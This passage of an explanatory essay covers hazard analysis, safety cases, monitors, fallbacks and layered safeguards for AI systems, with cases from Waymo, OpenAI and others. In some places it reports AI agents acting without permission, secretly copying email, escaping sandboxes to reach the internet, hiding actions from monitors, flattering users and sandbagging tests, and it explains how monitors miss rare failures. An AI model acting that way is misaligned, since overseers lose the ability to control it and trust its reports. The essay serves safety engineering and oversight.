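The multiplication is wrong if two events share a cause. Suppose the agent usually picks the wrong database because its name looks like that of a test copy. The same name misleads the engineer, who approves 80% of these commands, although she approved only 10% of the bad commands in drills. Suppose also that one wrong command in five deletes a whole storage volume with the backups inside it, as happened at PocketOS. The chance of having no usable backup after a deletion is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24, and the calculation becomes:

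P(loss) = 0.0001 × 0.8 × 0.24 ≈ 0.00002

The company would lose its records about once every 52 days. The agent sends no more wrong commands than before, and separate tests of the engineer and the backup system could still produce the original figures. An analyst can correct the tree by adding the misleading name and the shared volume as separate events. This is more precise than applying the beta-factor model to the whole system, but the analyst has to think of the shared causes first.

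### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Its main guide is Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*. As Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback the controller gets.
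3. For each command, list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe command.

In the third stage, engineers check each command for four kinds of problem. For the agent's delete command, they might find these:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The agent leaves a temporary copy of customer data where outsiders can read it |
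| The command itself causes a hazard | The agent deletes records that the company still needs |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the old records before the new copy is complete |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops a long deletion halfway, leaving orders without customers |

Now suppose the company asks the agent to free up space. The agent moves old customer records to an archive and deletes the originals, and the engineer approves because this is what the company wanted. The archive erases its contents after 60 days, and the backup system discards its copies after 30. Three months later the records are gone, although every part did what its designers specified. FMEA would show no failed component, and the fault tree has no branch for this loss because the backup system was working.

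The fourth stage often uncovers a controller's mistaken belief about the process it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft computer that disables the thrusters in flight because it wrongly calculates that the craft has landed. The database agent similarly acted as if the archive were permanent. The company could tell the agent how long the archive keeps data, or block the deletion until a permanent copy exists.

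*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment conflicts with a work meeting. Although no tool malfunctions and nobody attacks the agent, it moves the meeting and reveals the reason to colleagues in an email.

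Doshi and colleagues started from what each affected person values, such as privacy, and derived rules that software outside the model can enforce. One rule blocks any email containing details that are private from its recipient. When they checked a formal model of the system, they quickly found leaks without the rules, but none with the rules in any sequence of actions up to a set length. They had not yet built the software for a working agent, and the rules protect only data correctly labelled as private.

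FMEA is therefore the best of the three for finding faults in individual parts, including parts that nobody had connected with a catastrophe. A fault tree shows how several faults combine and gives a probability, but only for the catastrophe at its top. STPA can find harm that occurs without any fault, but it doesn't give a probability, so the company can't use it to tell whether the archive or the misleading name is more urgent. In all three, a mistaken judgement about severity can end the analysis too early, as Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX software did.

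### Why learned components strain these methods

These methods work best when engineers know what each part should do and how often it fails. The National Academies explain that a learned component has training examples instead of a written specification. Developers cannot collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption that when an input falls between two examples, the component's response will fall between its responses to those examples.

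The National Academies describe an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. An engineer preparing an FMEA could hardly have listed "mistakes a dog on snow for a bear". The entry would probably be "wrong classification", which covers every error but doesn't help prevent any particular one. A specification for the database agent has a similar problem, because the same delete command is correct in one database and disastrous in another.

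The agent also has no fixed failure rate to put in a fault tree, because distribution shift can change the rate. If misleading names cause most of the agent's wrong commands, a reorganisation that makes such names more common will raise the rate even if the model stays the same.

An update can change the behaviour too. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it was more likely than its predecessor to go ahead without a user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A company that had analysed its database agent with the older model would have had to repeat much of that analysis before switching to Astra. New abilities can also make old tests inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long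 tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

STPA works better than the other two methods because it needs no failure rates and can treat the agent as one controller among several. But the fourth stage is hard to carry out when the agent is a language model, because many different causes can lead it to issue the same bad command. Each new tool also adds commands to analyse.

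The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They suggest dividing a system's work into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that high accuracy in common, easy cases can't make up for failures in rare, dangerous ones. A separate team should collect the test data, and several teams could write the requirements independently to see whether they agree. Even so, estimates of how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs assume that those it meets in use will resemble those in the tests, which nobody can check before deployment.

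Another approach is to apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the process of developing a model, as in recent work cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026). Steps in that process, such as labelling images, are easier to list than a finished model's possible errors.

### A safety case for the database agent

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The company's case might look like this:

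- **Main claim:** in its present job, the agent will cause a permanent loss of customer records less than once in 100 years.
- **Argument:** a permanent loss requires both a deletion and a failure to restore the data, and no single key or supplier can cause both.
- **Supporting claim 1:** the agent's key can't delete live records. *Evidence:* the key's permissions, and failed attempts by staff to delete dummy records with it.
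- **Supporting claim 2:** the company can restore the database. *Evidence:* monthly restoration drills from a copy held by another supplier under another key.
- **Supporting claim 3:** these claims will remain true. *Evidence:* a procedure that suspends the agent after any change to its model, tools or permissions until staff have repeated the tests.

The company couldn't establish the main claim by testing alone. At 1,000 tasks a day, a hundred years is 36.5 million tasks, and by the rule of three the company would need about 110 million tasks without a loss, or 300 years of operation. The argument instead relies on permissions and backups, which are much easier to check than the model's behaviour.

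A critic can now challenge a particular step. For example, the argument would fail for the archive accident if the second supplier's copy also expired after 30 days. The monthly drills would not reveal this, because they test only whether the company can restore the newest copy.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, mainly vehicles. The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. The National Academies describe it as a good example of how to develop safety cases, which should cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and ways to reduce risk. The standard lists many hazards and topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, and developers must track indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road.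 It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers a single learned component. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, which for the hospital's triage model might look like this:

1. Scope: the hospital's hazard analysis shows that a low ranking for a patient with sepsis could be fatal.
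2. Requirements: the model must rank at least 99.9% of sepsis patients as urgent, including those over 80.
3. Data: the developers show that the training and test records include enough patients of each kind.
4. Learning: they justify their choice of model and training method.
5. Verification: they test the model against the requirements on records it has never processed.
6. Deployment: they show that it still meets the requirements inside the hospital's software, and they plan for its errors.

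Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled data before deployment, so it fits the triage model better than the database agent. A company that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it would struggle to complete the third and fourth stages.

### Safety cases at frontier developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and deliberately underperform in tests. Hazard analysis was less developed, and Mylius found in 2025 that developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to identify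 hazards. A safety case based on hazards identified this way may be well argued but address the wrong ones.

OpenAI made a more detailed proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. It says developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

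The documents would cover the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its actions. Under the proposed review, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team responsible for the run would look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If someone found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would have to pause all the affected runs.

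These guidelines apply only to training (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so they would not cover a coding agent at a customer's company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. But a developer's review can't account for every customer's keys and backups, so the company with the database would still need its own safety case.

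### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook, has argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The crash of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, supports her argument. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. They had also left unresolved about 40% of the hazards they listed.

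The review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and calling them "risk cases". OpenAI's dissent report also addresses the same criticism by giving someone the job of finding faults. That should help, although the dissenter works for the same company and may share its assumptions. Thezvi also worries about listing known risks, and doubts that even full compliance with OpenAI's guidelines would be a sufficient safety case for very advanced AI.

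Another criticism is that safety cases rarely include an estimate of how confident the reader should be. The main claim can be much less certain than any of the claims supporting it. Suppose it depends on ten supporting claims and the reviewers are 95% sure of each. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

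In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case and showed that they could give implausible results. A case without a number can still show reviewers where they disagree, but this is less helpful to somebody who has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion claim is true.

The hardest criticism to answer is that developers choose the evidence. If a company runs ten sets of tests and describes only the eight that its model passed, every statement in its safety case can be true and the conclusion still wrong. Outside access is the obvious remedy. The four organisations that agreed in November to examine OpenAI's models from the inside are meant to complement its safety cases, and one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

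- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on each other. If the fourth is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these limits affect its conclusions. Thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The arrangement is still a clear improvement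 on a safety case that only the developer can check.

### Evidence that the methods work

There is little evidence that these methods find more hazards. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But this is Google's own estimate, made after the incidents, and nobody tried another method on the same system for comparison.

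In a 2015 controlled experiment by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, including a train door and anti-lock brakes. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. In a 2019 case study of a car's collision-avoidance system, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA uncovered almost all the same types of hazard. In practice the methods may overlap more than the database example suggests, perhaps because a good analyst notices dangers that the method doesn't strictly cover.

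Language models could reduce the cost of these analyses, but they may also miss hazards or invent them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools and derived 29 rules for them, covering the analysis the model writes and the checks around it, including the engineer on call.

It is harder still to show that hazard analysis or safety cases prevent accidents. Catastrophic accidents are rare, and a country or company that introduces safety cases usually changes its inspections, equipment and training at the same time. For example, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any later improvement could have come from either change.

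## Limiting the damage of a failure in operation

Hazard analysis can miss a danger, and a safety case can rest on a false claim, so engineers also plan for failures that happen anyway. Some measures are in place before a failure starts, while others detect it, interrupt it or repair the damage.

### Before a failure

**Staged release** means giving a new version to a few users first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the supplier of the triage model sends a faulty update to two of its two hundred hospitals for a one-week trial. At 100,000 patients a year each, the two hospitals treat about 3,800 patients that week. If the fault causes a severe error in one patient in 1,000, there will be about four such errors, compared with nearly 400 if every hospital had received the update. But if it affects only one patient in a million, there is a 99.6% chance that no such error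 will occur during the trial.

Staged release also depends on developers measuring the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though some expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update to everyone, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

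**Narrow permissions** limit what a failing system can reach, but only if staff know what each permission allows, which PocketOS's staff did not. OpenAI had a similar problem after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it cut most of its training environments' outside connections but kept those to logging, metrics and authentication services. Its test agents later found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

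**Separate backups** saved PocketOS, because its hosting company had a copy at another site. Backups are reliable only if somebody has checked that they work. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the staff found that none of their five backup and replication methods was working properly. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

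### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor is a program that watches a system in use and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Some monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies give the example of a car that should drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. Its monitor might use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for fog, but it will misjudge fog if the camera software does.

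A more general monitor, called a novelty detector, compares the model's internal representation of a new input with its representations of familiar ones. This can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. One that has learned to tell lorries from cars may have no way to represent whether a vehicle is on fire, so it might treat a burning lorry like any other. More varied training data helps, but unfamiliar examples are hard to collect because developers usually train the model on the ones they find, which makes them familiar.

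Other monitors check for abnormal behaviour, such as an agent deleting thousands of records. OpenAI's monitoring caught the October agent that wrote scripts to copy email.

All monitors raise false alarms, and these are a serious problem when the real event is rare. Let p be the probability of the event, d the share of events the monitor catches, and f the share of normal cases it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is real is:

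P(real) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a month, and on average one task would end in catastrophe. A monitor catches 99% of catastrophes, and an engineer needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 833 hours |
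| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 50% | 5 minutes |

If one case in a million is catastrophic, a monitor that classifies 99% of both normal and catastrophic cases correctly raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Engineers who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss the real one. The company can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more catastrophes. If a setting that raises ten false alarms a month catches only 60% of catastrophes, the engineers have few alarms to check, but the company misses 40 times as many catastrophes as it did when the monitor caught 99%.

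The right setting depends on what a false alarm costs. If H is the harm that a correct alarm prevents and C is the cost of a false one, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when:

dpH > fC

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor pays for itself if the catastrophe would cost more than about 10,000 times as much as a check. If each check takes $5 of an engineer's time, that threshold is about $50,000. Losing a customer database could easily cost more, so even 10,000 false alarms a month might be worth the expense, as long as the engineers keep checking them properly.

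Automatic responses that cause little disruption avoid much of this problem. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. This takes a few seconds, so the car can do it often. A slower, more thorough monitor can also check the first monitor's alarms. If the first wrongly flags one normal task in 100 and the second wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those, only one normal task in 100,000 reaches an engineer. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

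A monitor also has to receive a record of everything the system does. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

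### The Simplex design

Once a monitor detects a problem, something has to take over. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design, in which a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified stands ready to replace a complex one that they can't verify. It repeats three steps, many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
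2. A small decision program checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot, and the simple controller can only brake. The robot moves at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and runs the check every t seconds. The network may stay in control while the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than:

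vt + v²/(2a)

A robot that moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and runs a check every tenth of a second needs at most 2.2 metres to stop. Engineers only have to verify the brakes, the sensors and a short program to know that the robot will stop in time, even if they don't understand the network.

But the guarantee depends on those figures. On ice, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.25 metres per second squared, and it would need 8.2 metres to stop. If the program still used the limit of 2.2 metres, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.7 metres per second, only slightly slower than before. The decision program also needs the obstacle's location, which Cruise's taxi did not have when it started to pull over.

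Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a success. Its designers combined new, sophisticated flight-control software with a second controller based on the older 747's well-understood control rules. Many AI systems have no such fallback. A hospital can return to its paper triage procedure, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can finish a coding agent's half-completed task. The agent can stop and call an engineer, but this is safe only if the task can be left half-finished without causing harm.

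### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, on the assumption that a stationary car is less dangerous than a moving one. This is often true of one car on an ordinary day, but on 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco needed the fallback at about the same time.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it has made the safest choice. The staff advise the car rather than drive it, and the car then normally proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had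 fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts.

That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent requests faster than Waymo's remote assistants could answer. Waymo had about 70 of these assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cars stood still while they waited for an answer, some in the middle of intersections. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports from a later hearing that there were 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each car had about two stoppages on average.

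A simplified calculation shows how quickly such a service can become overloaded. Suppose all 70 assistants serve these 800 cars and each request takes one minute:

| Driving time between a car's requests | Assistants needed to avoid a queue | Cars waiting in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | 0 |
| 8 minutes | 89 | 170 |
| 4 minutes | 160 | 450 |

If each car requests help once an hour, most of the assistants are idle, and a manager might reasonably think there are too many of them. When the rate rises to once every four minutes, more than half of the cars are stopped in the road waiting for help. The actual queue depended on figures that Waymo has not published, and its assistants may also have had to help cars in other cities.

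The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stationary cars directly hindered emergency responders. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

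Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It did not do this immediately because its procedure was to get passengers to their destinations, and because the electricity company had forecast that power would return sooner than it did.

The fallback was reasonable for a single car. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, argued instead that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed a human check.

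The 7,000 crossings give Riggs some support, but a person confirmed some of them, so they don't show how safely the cars would have crossed without help. As a compromise, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

These changes did not prevent the next large jam. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis stalled among more than 100,000 people who had come to watch fireworks. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked California to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events. These tests would have to include many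 cars at once, since testing one car would have missed the problem in December.

### Halts and shutdowns

A trading halt stops all traders at once, so it can interrupt a failure that no single firm controls. American exchanges strengthened their halts after the Flash Crash. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

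Halts are based on the assumption that traders make better decisions when they have time to think. A halt can interrupt a panic, but prices can still fall afterwards if the news is bad. The exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market kept working, although shares ended three of those days lower than when the halt began.

A trading halt can even cause a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading at falls of 5% and 7%, which are common in its market. Many analysts believe investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

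Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works on a similar principle. It gives people time to notice a mistake by an agent that acts in seconds, and it causes little inconvenience because hardly anybody needs to destroy data immediately.

**Shutdown** is the simplest response, but it works only if it reaches every copy of the system and stopping is safe. OpenAI missed a running version of its research model when it shut down that model family in July. Developers can't recall models that anyone can download, and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that experts doubt a legally required "kill switch" could reach every AI system. Flight controls can't safely stop while an aircraft is in the air, so they need a fallback that keeps working.

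### How well people intervene

Most of these measures eventually depend on a person. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car, and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. A car at 65 mph travels nearly 80 metres in that time. Averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds, partly because some situations were much more urgent. These figures measure only how quickly drivers responded, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly.

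People who have only been watching an automated system find it harder to take over, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had relied on it were slower to make decisions afterwards and knew less about the situation. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions.

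In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had over four minutes to respond, far more than the drivers in Zhang's studies, and they were paying attention, unlike the operator in Tempe. But they never understood that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people aboard. Control had returned to them in a confusing situation, just when the instruments the autopilot relied on had failed.

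The number of people available matters as well as their skill. Waymo's assistants could probably have handled a request from any one car easily, but hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

### Rollback, recall and repair

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. It works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers because the developer can switch every user back, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. But it requires that the affected machines can still receive the old version. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had not staged the release of this kind of update and later promised to do so. A rollback can also make a failure worse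 if staff misidentify the faulty code, as happened at Knight Capital.

A recall repairs a product already in use, and for a robotaxi this usually means new software. It assumes that engineers have found the real cause and that their repair also covers the next, slightly different case. Waymo's record in 2026 shows how difficult that is:

| Problem | First response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
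| Cars entered motorway construction zones | Pause of motorway rides in May, recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June | Motorway rides resumed in July. California banned them from 11 November after three cars entered another closed construction zone |
| Cars entered flooded roads | Recall of nearly 4,000 cars in May | A car entered a flooded street in Atlanta. On 18 November Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars stalled in floodwater |

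CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describe the construction cases, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes the floods. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. The department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

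These repeated failures show that the repairs were incomplete, but the repairs may still have helped. Waymo expanded its service in California in August, and nobody has published how often its cars approached a construction zone before and after the recall. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also tests in stages, first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. This testing did not prevent the failures, perhaps because construction zones vary so much.

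### Pauses and rehearsals in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the 11-day pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its closed test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October, now without internet access.

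OpenAI used the pause to find and fix weaknesses, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other companies use. But the pause did not stop the models from misbehaving. The agent that wrote the secret email scripts did so on 17 October, during training after the pause. No company has published figures that would show whether such behaviour became rarer.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The decision kept customers from using a model that was too ready to act without permission. Shelving the release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing.

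Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no incident of its own prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

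The delay is only partial, because smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It is too early to tell whether this work will make the next model safer. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

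Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through disaster scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, electricity or water. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

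There is no evidence yet that these rehearsals would reduce the damage. Much of the planning reportedly concerns how to brief Congress after an incident, which would not help restore a water supply. Talking through an incident can't test whether a shutdown switch works, though it can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. OpenAI's September tests were more useful as a drill because agents attacked the real defences and some of the attacks succeeded.

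### Layers that fail together

Since every measure can fail, engineers use several layers of them. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese: an accident happens only when the holes line up. If each layer misses one failure in ten and the misses are independent, three layers together miss one in 1,000.

Layers often share a weakness, however. Suppose that each layer still misses 10% of failures, but in one case in a hundred a shared weakness disables all of them:

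| Number of layers | Failures missed, independent layers | Failures missed, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

If the layers of protection share a weakness, the fourth and fifth add almost nothing. Common causes of failure have the same effect in the beta-factor model. Removing the shared weakness would help far more than adding a sixth layer.

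Waymo had several layers of protection in December 2025: the car's own rules for dark signals, remote assistants, a hotline for emergency services, and workers who could move a stranded car. The power cut strained them all, a problem that an engineer assessing each layer on an ordinary day would not have found. It made the cars less certain, and their requests overwhelmed the remote assistants. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline, and the traffic jams would have slowed anyone trying to reach the cars.

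Layers of protection should have different weaknesses, as OpenAI's did in its September tests. Agents found ways out of their closed environments, but OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The claim is OpenAI's own and covers only the attacks that its agents tried.

A language model may be a poor monitor for another model from the same developer, because a misleading database name could fool both. A fixed rule that blocks deletions doesn't depend on either model's judgement. Engineers can look for shared weaknesses by listing what each safeguard needs, such as electricity, a network connection, a particular model or a few key staff. They can then remove one of these in a drill to see how many safeguards stop working.
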